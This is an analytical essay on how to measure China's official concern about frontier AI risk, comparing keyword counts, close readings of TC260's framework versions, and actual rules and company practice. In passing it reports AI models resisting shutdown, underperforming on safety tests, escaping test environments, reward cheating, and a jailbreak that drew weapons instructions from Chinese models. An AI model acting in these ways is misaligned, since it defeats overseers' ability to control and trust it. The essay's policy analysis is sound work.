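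A sensible compromise is to record when each set phrase first appears, when its wording changes and how many texts repeat it. The number of repetitions measures how widely officials have adopted the phrase, and the dates show when someone may have made a decision. A change deserves more weight if it appears in both languages and in later texts from other ministries.

### Audience and joint authorship

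Officials also speak about danger differently depending on their audience and whose AI they are discussing. Nairobi Law Monthly's *Runaway AI growth in U.S. could doom humanity* reports that Zhang Hanhui, China's ambassador to Russia, warned in an interview with the Russian news agency TASS that uncontrolled AI development in the United States could become a catastrophe for all humanity. The defence ministry's reference to *The Terminator* was also made while criticising the American military.

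A keyword count would treat both as attention to catastrophic risk, which in a sense they are. But they are poor evidence that Beijing worries about Chinese models or would use the same language at a meeting with American officials. The word "catastrophe" also comes from the article's paraphrase, while in the quotation that follows the ambassador speaks of "tragic outcomes". An analyst should at least record the audience and the country being criticised, so that readers can see whether a rise in alarming language comes mostly from attacks on the United States.

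Joint authorship can have an even larger effect. In November 2025, an expert committee of the World Internet Conference, which the internet regulator organises, published a report on AI safety and governance. Yi Zeng co-led it with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, and about 40 experts from Chinese and foreign institutions contributed. According to *AI Safety in China #24*, the report covers cyberattacks, CBRN misuse, loss of control as AI approaches superintelligence, and risks to "human survival". It also proposes international emergency procedures under which developers could suspend dangerous experiments and stop deploying a model.

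None of the five official texts in the worked example mentions CBRN misuse or existential harm. If an analyst added this report to the 2025 texts, both entries for that year would change from "no" to "yes", and the 2025 texts would appear to show more concern about frontier risk than the 2026 texts. The analyst could not tell from the count how much of the wording came from Chinese experts and how much from their foreign colleagues.

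By contrast, Concordia AI found that the official summaries of the same conference's opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI and did not address its safety. Part of this difference comes from genre and length. The report may still influence the regulator, as Concordia AI suggests, but it belongs in a separate category for expert or jointly written documents so that it isn't mistaken for a statement by the Chinese government.

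### Correcting a count

If an analyst can estimate precision and recall, a rough correction is possible:

true passages ≈ hits × precision ÷ recall

Multiplying the number of hits by precision removes the false hits, and dividing by recall adds back the passages that the search missed. This works only if a hit is defined as a passage with at least one keyword, so that a paragraph that uses *shikong* three times counts once.

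The numbers below are invented. They show how keyword counts could change if officials moved from varied language, such as Zhang's "wild horse", to a standard term.

| Invented example | Hits | Precision | Recall | Estimated true passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 20 | 90% | 30% | 60 |
| 2026 | 60 | 80% | 60% | 80 |

The raw count triples, but the estimated number of passages rises by a third. Most of the apparent growth comes from better recall, because the search finds a larger share of the passages once officials use the expected word. Recall should therefore be measured separately for each year. Applying the 2023 figure of 30% to both years would put the 2026 total at 160 instead of 80.

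Precision is fairly easy to estimate by reading a sample of the hits. Recall takes much more work, because coders have to look for passages the search missed, which means reading text without relying on the keywords. If 2% of passages are about the risk, they need to read about 1,000 to find 20.

Even then the estimate is imprecise. Suppose coders find 20 relevant passages from 2026 and the search had caught 12 of them. Recall is then 60%, as in the table, but because the sample is so small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 78%. The corrected total for 2026 could then be anywhere from about 62 to 124, before allowing for error in the other figures. The change from 60 in 2023 could therefore be anything from almost none to a doubling.

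### Which remedies help

The quickest improvement is to write rules for phrases instead of single words. A rule can exclude 和平与安全 (peace and security) and 自主可控 (independent and controllable), and include 超出人类掌控 (beyond human control) alongside *shikong*. But analysts may add phrases from texts they already know. A rule for "wild horse", for example, will find Zhang's speech but perhaps no other text. Analysts should therefore write the rules using one set of texts and measure precision and recall on another.

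Comparing the Chinese and English versions of each text catches a different kind of error. If a keyword appears in only one version, as with the defence ministry's extra clause, the analyst should read the passage. The analyst should normally rely on the Chinese version of a text that Chinese officials wrote. If a report was written jointly, neither version is obviously the original, so the analyst should state which one they used.

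Hand-checked samples are more useful than either of these because they show how often the search is wrong. Each period and document type needs its own sample, because a search that works well on technical frameworks, where terms are standard, may miss half the warnings in speeches.

A language model can read every passage and could recognise Zhang's stop button without a rule for it. It can also mistake general talk of governance for a specific risk, a fault known from the AGORA project. Before using a model, analysts should compare its codes with those of people who have read the same passages in Chinese, including passages with metaphors, content rules and set phrases. Removing dates and speakers' names from the test passages also helps, because human coders who expect concern to have grown may read more of it into a speech from 2026, and a model may show the same bias.

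## What close reading shows about the priority given to a named risk

Even a corrected keyword count gives a passing reference to loss of control the same weight as a detailed plan for preventing it. A close reader can distinguish the two by checking, for each risk, whether the drafters described how the harm would happen, whether they ranked the risk against other risks or aims, and whether they assigned anyone a task to address it.

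Close reading works best on successive versions of one document. The author, genre and purpose stay roughly the same, so a changing mix of texts can't explain the differences. Comparing versions also shows what the drafters removed, which a collection of quotations almost never does. TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, provides the best material because it has addressed the same risks repeatedly since early 2024.

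### A warning that disappeared from the standard

TC260's February 2024 technical document on generative AI mentioned deception, self-replication and the use of AI to make chemical or biological weapons, but set no tests for them. The draft national standard that followed in May 2024 left out the passage on long-term risks. The omission seems to have lasted, since Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* reported in 2025 that the final versions of China's first national standards on AI security kept the drafts' focus on current harms.

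The change between the February and May texts is more likely to reflect the limits of a standard than a loss of interest in these risks at TC260. A standard has to contain requirements that someone can check, and in 2024 there was no agreed test for whether a model could copy itself. Four months after the May text, TC260 wrote about loss of control at greater length in the first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, where nothing had to be testable. An analyst who had compared only the February and May texts would have reported falling concern.

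### Three versions of the framework

The table shows what TC260 wrote about loss of control in each of the five texts. It is based on the Chinese text of version 3.0 and on analysts' accounts of all five.

| TC260 text | Description of the risk | Rank or position | What anyone should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical document, Feb 2024 | Models that deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves | None stated | Providers should be cautious |
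| Draft standard, May 2024 | None | None | Nothing |
| Framework 1.0, Sept 2024 | Future AI might gather resources, copy itself and seek power | None stated | General provisions on keeping human control |
| Framework 2.0, Sept 2025 | Similar, but following a sudden leap in intelligence | Human control comes first in an appendix on trustworthy AI | Build in human control at critical stages; add circuit breakers |
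| Framework 3.0, Sept 2026 | Reported cases of models refusing shutdown, deceiving testers and escaping test environments | Last of five principles | Developers should check safety during training; people should approve agents' high-risk actions |

In Version 1.0, TC260 wrote that it could not rule out a future AI that obtained resources on its own, copied itself, became self-aware and competed with humans for control. Prothom Alo's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters story, calls this China's first explicit scenario of future loss of control. The description is fair if a scenario means an account of how the harm would happen, since the February document had only named some of the abilities involved.

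Chinese experts who wrote about version 1.0 emphasised different parts of it. According to Concordia AI, a researcher at a government security evaluation centre highlighted the provisions on human control and emergency response. Experts at Zhongguancun Lab, a national laboratory, called catastrophic AI risks "unknown unknowns" and quoted the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The article from a standards institute was mostly about developing standards.

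In January 2025 TC260 published a draft plan listing 24 current and future standards to put the framework into practice. The new standards were to cover subjects including loss of control, alignment and safety guardrails. This brought loss of control closer to a specific duty, but only as a plan to write a standard. For example, the plan proposed a guide to building guardrails against loss of control, but Concordia AI could not tell whether anyone was working on it.

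In version 2.0, TC260 added a principle called "trusted application, preventing loss of control". An expert commentary on the regulator's website explained that the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival, and referred to AI "breaking loose". *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) points out that TC260 now also proposed remedies, including circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. These resemble the stop button that Ambassador Zhang Jun had asked for two years earlier.

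TC260 also wrote more about weapons in Version 2.0. Version 1.0 had said that AI could lower the barriers to making them. Version 2.0 warned of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities of nuclear, biological, chemical, and missile weapons", and said that terrorists might obtain such knowledge through AI systems that retrieve documents. A search for "loss of control" would find this warning, which could easily be misclassified as being about AI escaping its operators when it is about dangerous knowledge reaching the wrong people.

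Some of TC260's proposed remedies were more concrete than others. To limit weapons misuse, it proposed keeping sensitive data on these weapons out of training, which a developer could act on. For the danger that criminals might adapt open-source models, it proposed only that the assessment of how flaws spread from such models "should be strengthened". Sheehan and Singer call the technical remedies for open-source risks unsatisfying, but consider the acknowledgement of those risks significant because it was the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the subject.

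Version 2.0 covered nearly thirty risks, and Sheehan and Singer could not tell how the Communist Party ranked them. TC260 introduced a method for grading risk by how intelligent a system is, what it is used for and how widely it is used. But the method was meant for other regulators to adapt to their own sectors, and it left open whether loss of control mattered more than, for example, job losses.

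The largest change in version 3.0 is the shift from imagined future systems to reported behaviour. In a boxed passage, TC260 cites industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script to continue a task, deliberately did badly in a test to get a better safety result, or broke out of a test environment into real outside systems. TC260 concludes that such behaviour makes it harder to control a system, interrupt it or trust its evaluation.

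Part of this change is due to there being fewer incidents to describe in 2024. But TC260 still chose to include recent incidents, and its 2025 standards show that it can leave frontier risk out. The box is therefore reasonable evidence of increased attention, though weaker evidence than a comparison of the two texts alone would suggest.

The box doesn't contain the word *shikong* (失控, loss of control), so a keyword search would miss one of the framework's most specific passages on the subject. The word does appear in a passage on robots, as one of several faults that could disrupt a fleet of machines in a warehouse or factory. It also appears in the fifth principle, which has the same title as the principle introduced in version 2.0. TC260's example there is now "loss of control of agent behaviour", where agents are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. Human survival appears under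 the first principle instead, as the last of four things that AI could endanger. The fifth principle's title may therefore now refer to a present danger rather than a distant one, a change that a count of headings would miss.

The framework's ranking of safety against development is harder to interpret. In one sentence, TC260 gives development and safety equal weight, makes promoting innovation the "first task" (第一要务), and makes preventing risk the "starting point and ultimate aim" (出发点和落脚点). An analyst could support a different conclusion by quoting each of these alone. The same sentence calls for study of shared norms for dealing with catastrophic AI risks, but doesn't say who should do it. This still goes further than the five diplomatic texts in the keyword example, which don't mention catastrophe.

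Page numbers in the table of contents give a rough measure of how much space each topic gets. An appendix on managing the risks of AI agents takes up about nine of the Chinese text's 48 pages, or 19%. Much of it would not count as frontier risk, because many dangers of agents are ordinary ones such as stolen credentials. The chapter classifying risks takes up about 11 pages, of which two cover "secondary" risks. TC260 puts AI escaping human control in this class, along with harm to society and the environment, but puts deceptive models under "inherent" risks. An analyst who measured only one of these classes would miss some of the frontier risks.

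### How much a duty in the framework is worth

The duties in version 3.0 are more specific than the earlier ones, but they are still guidance. In *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's* (The Indian Express), the technology analyst Poe Zhao notes that the framework calls for developers to validate safety during training but gives independent evaluators no enforceable right to continuing access throughout.

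Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, gives the guidance somewhat more weight. He says in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that regulators can use the framework as a yardstick for judging companies, even though it isn't mandatory. Both descriptions may be accurate. Geopolitechs' earlier commentary, *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, describes the annual updates as a way for the internet regulator to keep its influence without issuing new binding rules.

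TC260's more operational documents contain less about frontier risk. A week after version 2.0, TC260 released guidelines on classifying and responding to AI security incidents. Concordia AI found that they did not explicitly address frontier risks, although an emergency guide would be an obvious place to do so. TC260 later published a 90-page report on AI agents that identified 11 threats. According to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, the report dealt mainly with near-term problems such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools. Concordia AI inferred some concern about losing human control from the report's proposals for limiting agents' autonomy.

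These documents and the standards together suggest that TC260 has written most about frontier risk in the texts that require the least. That may change as tests improve and more of the planned standards appear.

TC260 wrote version 1.0 of the framework to implement a diplomatic initiative and translated every version into English, so the framework could be mainly a message to foreigners. However, Sheehan and Singer conclude that version 2.0 was primarily for a domestic audience, which they argue makes it more likely to reflect real thinking about risk. Its predecessor had led to Chinese standards, and TC260 released version 2.0 during a national cybersecurity week, shortly before a UN meeting where China promoted a different and vaguer initiative.

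Version 3.0 came out days before Xi's visit to Washington, but TC260's usual schedule explains the date well enough without a diplomatic motive. It had also released both earlier versions in September, and Xinhua reports that the third appeared at the opening of the same annual cybersecurity event.

### A risk acknowledged and ranked low

CAICT, a think tank under China's industry ministry, published a 58-page report on AI safety on 24 November 2025. Its "frontier risks" category covered models that resist alignment or develop self-awareness. In a keyword count, the report would probably have looked like strong evidence of attention to loss of control.

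The report also proposed setting priorities by how severe and how likely a harm is, and how mature the technology is. *AI Safety in China #24* gives the results.

| Risk | Reasons | Governance priority |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harms already occurring in current systems | High severity, high likelihood | High |
| Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries | Relatively low severity, high likelihood, mature technology | Medium |
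| Self-awareness and loss of control in general AI | Very high severity, low near-term likelihood, immature technology | Medium to low |
| Uses still at the proof-of-concept stage | New or limited threats | Low |

Loss of control therefore ranked below leaks from chatbots, even though CAICT considered it far more severe. CAICT recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation for loss of control, but it had done more practical work on cyberattacks, testing 15 coding models and finding that non-experts could get working attack code from them in 32.7% of attempts. It didn't discuss CBRN risks, which Concordia AI found surprising because CAICT's president had previously stressed their importance.

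CAICT's "medium to low" is a ranking of what to govern first, not a settled Chinese view of the danger. Under its scheme, immature technology counts against a risk's priority, however severe the harm would be. The ranking also depends on the date. Ten months later, TC260 described models refusing to shut down as reported cases, which CAICT's scheme would probably score higher on likelihood and maturity. CAICT also answers to a different ministry from TC260's, so its ranking is only weak evidence of how the rest of the government would rank the risk.

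### A white paper that names one weapon

The State Council Information Office's arms control white paper, released three days after CAICT's report, is misleading in a different way. It called the risks of combining AI with dual-use chemicals, which have both peaceful and military uses, "increasingly prominent". Concordia AI believed it was the first policy document released directly by the central government to highlight that combination.

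The rule in the keyword example would give the white paper a "yes" for CBRN misuse, but the paper's sections on nuclear, biological and cyber issues don't mention dangers from AI. A reader who saw only the "yes" might assume that the central government had expressed concern about the whole range of CBRN misuse.

Omissions could mislead as well. Concordia AI suggests that the white paper mentioned chemicals to draw attention to a workshop on AI and chemical safety, which China had recently co-hosted with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. If so, the choice reflects the work China wanted to publicize rather than which weapon worried it most. Framework 2.0, published two months earlier under the internet regulator's guidance, had named nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. The white paper's omission of the other three is therefore weak evidence that officials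 had overlooked them.

### Expert readings of the overall trend

Analysts who read many of these documents mostly see growing concern about frontier risk, although they disagree about how firm it is. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, found mounting evidence that China shared Western scientists' worries about catastrophic AI. He argued that the concern began among elite scientists and then gained some traction in policy circles. One of his examples is the phrase "always under human control". A science ministry expert committee used it in ethical norms in 2021, and Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative gave it more authority by repeating it two years later.

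Sheehan was cautious about what such signals proved. He noted that the Bletchley Declaration placed no new requirements on China and that Beijing had another reason to sign, since it feared being excluded from international rule-making.

Sheehan also used a clause's position in a document to interpret it. In July 2024, the Third Plenum, a major Communist Party meeting, called for a system to oversee AI *anquan* (安全, safety or security). The clause appears in a subsection on public security that also covers disaster relief, food and drug safety, and biosafety. From this, he inferred that the Party meant large-scale threats to the public. He was confident that it did not mean politically sensitive content, which the document covers elsewhere.

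Later official commentary only partly supported this. An article in *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, discussed the safety of large general-purpose models. But the official explainer referred to employment, privacy and international norms, and did not explicitly mention frontier risk. Position helped rule out one meaning of *anquan*, but was not enough to establish which of the remaining meanings the Party intended.

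By October 2025, Sheehan and Singer thought Beijing might be giving "real weight" to safety rhetoric that had been mostly symbolic, though they said China still put development ahead of risk in both words and practice. A few months earlier, in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan 2025), they had written that policy had moved in cycles between control and growth since 2017, depending on how China saw its economy and its technological position. If they are right, the rise between 2023 and 2026 could be part of a cycle, and three years of documents would not be enough to distinguish it from a lasting change.

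Analysts also disagree about how far the scientists' concern has spread. Sheehan's 2024 argument relied on senior academics having a strong voice in Chinese policy. A year later, Geopolitechs described a calmer phase in which the government had become more cautious and many academic debates seemed to have little influence on policy. The 2026 framework somewhat supports Sheehan's argument, since scientists had been warning about the dangers it describes. But TC260 could have taken those dangers from news of recent incidents instead.

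Assessments from 2026 focus more on differences in priorities. In Channel NewsAsia's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, Concordia AI's chief executive, Brian Tse, says Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ in "how risks are framed and prioritised". In Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, the technology policy analyst Kendra Schaefer argues that China takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem. If she is right, a text could discuss loss of control at length without implying that Chinese developers should slow down.

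These assessments provide less independent confirmation than their number suggests. Sheehan wrote or co-wrote three of them, and Tse's organisation publishes many of the summaries on which other analysts rely. In a later essay, *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) argues that American officials can't simply believe Chinese counterparts who say they take a risk "very seriously", but that detailed talks often reveal whether the other side has thought hard about it. Close reading also treats specific detail as a sign of thought, but a document can't answer follow-up questions, and its drafters can borrow details from foreign research.

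### Why careful readers reach different conclusions

Specialists can interpret the same slogan differently. Sheehan wrote in 2024 that when senior leaders called for AI to be "safe, reliable and controllable", the context pointed to national security and sovereign control over the technology. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* reads the same slogan, in an essay by an author named Chen, as a sign of concern about loss of control. The two interpretations concern different texts, and both are plausible. Anyone using the slogan to measure a trend would get a different result depending on which interpretation they adopted.

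Readers also tend to notice the most alarming sentences. In the preface to version 3.0, TC260 wrote that AI was showing a "self-accelerating" trend through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to improve themselves. MIRI added the passage to its list of promising signals from China, and The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) also highlighted it.

The Korea Times summarised it as a warning about a trend that "could exceed human control". The Chinese text is more guarded. TC260 wrote that *whether* the speed and direction of technological change would outrun human prediction and control needed "attention and vigilance", without answering the question or assigning anyone a task. The sentence is also about the course of the technology as a whole, rather than a particular system escaping its operators.

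Commentators with different interests can emphasize different parts of the same document. MIRI's selection would lead a reader to expect a document mostly about AI escaping human control. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a South Korean commentary, acknowledges the catastrophic risks but gives more attention to ideology, cultural diversity and the right of countries not to be forced to take sides. It concludes that China's main fear is technology escaping the order of state and society.

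A partial remedy is to ask the same questions about risks that nobody finds striking. For example, TC260 calls the loss of control of agents a "prominent" (突出) risk, but the word doesn't single that risk out, because TC260 also uses it for the danger that foreign export controls will cut off China's supply of chips and software. It lists the supply danger among AI's inherent risks, the same class in which it puts models that deceive their testers.

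Close reading is slow, so analysts have covered only a few documents. Most of the evidence comes from one standards committee, where technical specialists write the documents, so the results may not apply to the diplomats who write most of China's UN statements. A fairer test would take a random sample of diplomatic texts from each year and have two people answer the three questions separately, without seeing the dates.

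## Comparing the language with what government and companies did

A text can describe loss of control in detail without leading anyone to act. If China's growing attention to frontier risk reflects growing concern, the country's rules, institutions, spending and company practices should also change after some delay.

The length of that delay is hard to estimate. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) opened 15 months after the Bletchley summit. TC260 published its first scenario of AI escaping control in September 2024, and the internet regulator and two other bodies issued a policy on "operational loss of control" in AI agents 20 months later, in May 2026. If 20 months is typical, a rule based on Xi's July 2026 speech would not appear until about March 2028. For now, analysts can test only the earlier language.

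Researchers should decide how much time to allow between words and action before looking at the outcomes, because otherwise they could excuse any failure to act by allowing more time. Action can also come before the words. The policy on agents appeared two months before Xi's speech, so the speech may have reflected decisions officials had already made.

Several outcomes could count, but few have good measurements.

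| Outcome | What would count | Measurement so far |
|---|---|---|
| Binding rules | A legal duty to prevent loss of control or weapons misuse | Descriptions of individual rules |
| Institutions | A body with staff, a budget and power to test models | Descriptions of individual bodies |
| Public spending | Money for frontier safety, compared with money for AI in general | Almost none, beyond topic counts for a few research calls |
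| Official testing | Published results on frontier risks | Results for a few risks |
| Company practice | Published safety limits, or releases delayed for safety | Grades for a few large companies |
| Model behaviour | Refusal of dangerous requests, honesty, resistance to tricks | Benchmark scores since 2025 |

### A new institute and new tests

The main new institution is CnAISDA, which launched in February 2025 alongside the Paris AI Action Summit as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. According to AI Frontiers, its founding document calls for early warning thresholds for AI systems that may pose "catastrophic or existential risks". None of the five official texts in the keyword example uses language this strong about AI risk.

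CnAISDA is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Lab. In 2025 it had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no Chinese-language website. Singer and colleagues found that, unlike the British and American institutes, it did not appear to test models itself. Because it mainly represents China abroad, much of what it produces is also language for foreign audiences. An analyst who counts its launch as action is therefore partly comparing China's international statements with more statements of the same kind.

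Some of its members do test models. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks and an analysis of the risks posed by Chinese and foreign models. The lab used testing software from Britain's AI safety institute. A further edition of the evaluations, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), followed in February 2026. Repeated testing takes staff and computing power, so it is better evidence of concern than a declaration.

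CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, also expanded its safety benchmark in February 2026. The new version covers deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. But Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that the tests CAICT announced for the first half of the year covered only some of these risks. CAICT's first results were about agents that run on users' own devices, and it was unclear when it would publish any on loss of control.

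TC260 set up a working group on AI safety in March 2026 under Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab. At its first meeting, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". TC260's six priorities for 2026 include agent safety and guardrails, but none of them names loss of control or CBRN misuse. Concordia AI, which has since joined the group, saw its creation as a sign that TC260 was giving safety a higher priority.

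### What the binding rules cover

China's binding rules match the language of its international texts least closely. In April 2026, the internet regulator and four other agencies issued a regulation on AI companions. It bans virtual partners for minors and requires parental consent for users under 14. The draft had required a human to take over in high-risk situations, such as when a user expressed suicidal thoughts, but the final version requires only "necessary intervention measures". Concordia AI concluded that the regulation had become softer overall but stricter on child protection.

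Other recent rules add little on frontier risk. According to Concordia AI, China's 2025 revision of its Cybersecurity Law added a clause on AI but no new legal requirements. New ethics measures require universities, research institutes and companies to set up committees that review AI projects before they start. These committees could stop dangerous experiments, depending on how officials implement the measures.

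Political content gets much more attention. Mint's *China is worried AI threatens party rule* describes rules formalised in November 2025 under which chatbots must pass an ideological test before release. The authorities also said they had removed 960,000 pieces of illegal or harmful AI-generated content in a three-month campaign. Analysts of these texts cite no comparable official enforcement figure for loss of control or weapons misuse.

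The May 2026 policy on agents comes closest to a frontier-risk rule. It asks developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and says users should keep the final decision. A Reuters story in The Tribune describes the provisions as "rules" that "require" these things, but Mint's *As US giants OpenAI and Anthropic warn about risks* refers to China's 2026 "guidelines" on agents. A coder should check the legal status of the Chinese text before recording the provisions as binding.

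China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which Brian Tse of Concordia AI said would be the first of its kind in the world. The standard will be much stronger evidence of attention to frontier risk than the policy if the final version makes companies test whether agents can escape their operators' control, but it will be little evidence if it deals mainly with stolen data and faulty software.

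A general AI law is further off. In early 2026, two groups of Chinese legal scholars covered extreme risks in their proposals for one, and one proposal would require developers to take measures against catastrophes caused by loss of control. But that April, two articles in state media argued against a unified AI law for now, and one described conditions as "not ripe". The proposals are evidence of the scholars' views, but legislators have not adopted them.

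### Could the existing rules cover frontier risk?

China Media Project argued in late 2025 that analysts should judge China's rhetoric by how Chinese models behave. Its researchers used a simple trick to get DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max to give instructions for making anthrax, explosives and fentanyl. They said OpenAI had blocked the trick long before, and it terminated their accounts after one such prompt. They asked why China, with so many AI rules, trailed the United States, which had few, on such a basic problem.

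The test was informal and covered two Chinese models, so it can't show how common the weakness was, only that the rules in force had not prevented it. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment similarly told Mint that Chinese chatbots often produced less violence and pornography than American ones, but that users could more easily trick them in English. Chinese models may therefore be safest in the areas where Chinese law is most demanding.

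Concordia AI's Kwan Yee Ng had offered a possible reply a year earlier in *AI Policy in China*. Chinese developers must assess the safety of their models before registering them with the government. Ng pointed out that regulators could use these procedures for frontier risks if they became concerned about such risks. For example, regulators could ask developers to assess whether a model helps users make biological weapons.

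This is a good reply to the claim that China lacks the means to regulate frontier risk, but a weaker one to the claim that the government isn't worried enough to do so. Adding a biological weapons test to an existing form would take far less work than building a new regulator, so administrative delay becomes a less plausible explanation the longer officials go without adding one. The first national standards, published in 2025, covered only current harms. One innocent explanation is that regulators were waiting for someone to develop reliable tests, since they could not require them of companies before then.

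### What companies promised and disclosed

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed safety commitments that closely follow the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the May 2024 summit in Seoul. CnAISDA presented a second round at the World AI Conference in July 2025, with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks. DeepSeek was absent from that round. AI Frontiers does not give a reason. DeepSeek could have disagreed, been reluctant to attract attention or missed a deadline.

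According to the same article, none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them. Signatories had promised to publish a framework explaining which risks they would consider intolerable and what they would do if a model came close to posing them. Compliance was uneven elsewhere too. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the American evaluation organisation METR, lists published frameworks from companies such as South Korea's Naver and the UAE's G42, but apparently none from a Chinese company.

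Publishing a framework is only modest evidence of good practice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve developers' frameworks and found many commitments vague. A company that adopted every leading practice found among its peers would score 54%, three times the median of 18%.

The Seoul claim needs a partial update. In August 2026, Z.ai, which signed at Seoul as Zhipu AI, delayed the open release of its GLM-5.3 model and limited the most sensitive hacking features to vetted security partners. According to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that he knew of no Chinese laboratory that had publicly given safety as a reason for such a delay before. Z.ai gave up something real by delaying, but the delay applied to one model and mostly to one danger. Under a Seoul framework,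 the company would also tell outsiders in advance under what conditions it would hold back its next model.

Z.ai's release can also support the opposite conclusion. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) describes it as part of a trend in which Chinese labs improve their open models' cyber skills while some American companies slow their releases. Both descriptions are accurate, so an analyst who coded the event only as "safety measure" or only as "risky release" would miss part of what happened.

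Other developers took steps that autumn. Seed, ByteDance's AI research unit, formed an alignment and preparedness team and began recruiting ten researchers, according to The News International's *China's ByteDance makes major AI safety push with global hiring drive*. Seed said the team would get computing resources comparable to those of its frontier-model teams. Concordia AI's October briefs also covered DeepSeek's work on agents that cheat to gain rewards in training, and Moonshot's limits on the use of its Kimi models for cyberattacks. Moonshot had faced pressure to act because Kimi K3 bypassed a British testing environment in August.

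These steps came close together after years of few such announcements from Chinese developers. They also followed serious incidents abroad, including one in July in which escaped OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Companies may have been reacting to the incidents, to Beijing's language or to both. On 1 September, Wang Lihong of the internet regulator warned about models that escape test environments and attack real systems, which is close to what happened at Hugging Face.

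The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gives a less favourable picture of disclosure. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using mostly public documents. DeepSeek received an F, and neither it nor Alibaba answered the institute's survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

America's xAI and France's Mistral also failed and did not answer, so nationality doesn't fully explain these results. Even a careful company would score badly on the index if it published nothing. DeepSeek does publish some information. According to China Media Project, a figure from DeepSeek's own papers put its vulnerability to such tricks at up to three times that of comparable models. The institute campaigns for strong action on catastrophic AI risk, which may influence what it chooses to grade.

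American companies are an imperfect standard. The same index reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. If American companies that discuss frontier risk at length do not act consistently with what they say, a similar gap in China does not by itself show that Chinese concern is insincere.

### Concordia AI's monitoring of models

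Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform provides the most direct evidence of how models behave. It scores models on capability and safety, and gives each a risk index in four areas. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* summarises the platform's first report, which covered 15 developers worldwide in the third quarter of 2025. The highest risk index in each area had risen over the previous year, by 50% for loss of control, 38% for biological risks, 31% for cyber offence and 17% for chemical risks.

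Among Chinese models, the index for the DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax families rose early and then fell for cyber, biological and chemical risks, while the index for Tencent's Hunyuan rose steeply for biological risks. The index for OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude stayed low in all four areas.

In May 2026, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. In August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. The August results came after a second version of the platform launched, so an analyst would need to check whether a change of method explains part of the rise.

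The May result casts some doubt on Chinese texts as a guide to practice. Official language had changed most on loss of control, but the models had not improved in that area. However, the platform covers models from several countries, and the headline result doesn't separate the Chinese ones.

Stagnation may also reflect how hard the problem is. Developers can train a model to refuse questions about pathogens more easily than they can make it reliably honest. The platform treats dishonesty as one warning sign for loss of control, and 30% of models scored below 50 points on its honesty test in 2025. A fairer test of Chinese concern would compare safety scores for Chinese and foreign models of similar capability, since a risk index can rise just because models have become more powerful.

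### Three explanations of the language

The first explanation, which Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China supports, is that Chinese officials are genuinely worried. When American AI executives called for a slower pace in September 2026, Channel NewsAsia reported that a China Daily editorial dismissed the proposal as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. The editorial does not rule out this explanation, because a government could fear loss of control and still reject a slowdown that it expected to leave its rivals ahead.

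However, officials may be genuinely worried about risks other than losing control of AI. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that China's minister of state security listed six main risks from AI in an essay that same month, including a threat to the political regime. He also warned that advanced American models endangered China's critical infrastructure. In DigiChina's forum, Rebecca Arcesati found it unclear whether China's leaders worried about alignment as AI safety researchers use the term. Spending on defence against American models would show that the minister was serious, but not that he feared losing control of Chinese models.

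The second explanation is that China wants international standing. China Media Project makes this case most strongly, pointing out that China's 2017 AI plan put national status ahead of security and growth among the technology's benefits. It also cites an official commentary on TC260's framework, which said the framework would help to "gain international trust" and support the global expansion of Chinese AI. But a commentary on the regulator's website by Wang Yingchun of Shanghai AI Lab, quoted by China Daily, described the framework's aims as protecting national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival. Official explanations of the same document thus include both motives.

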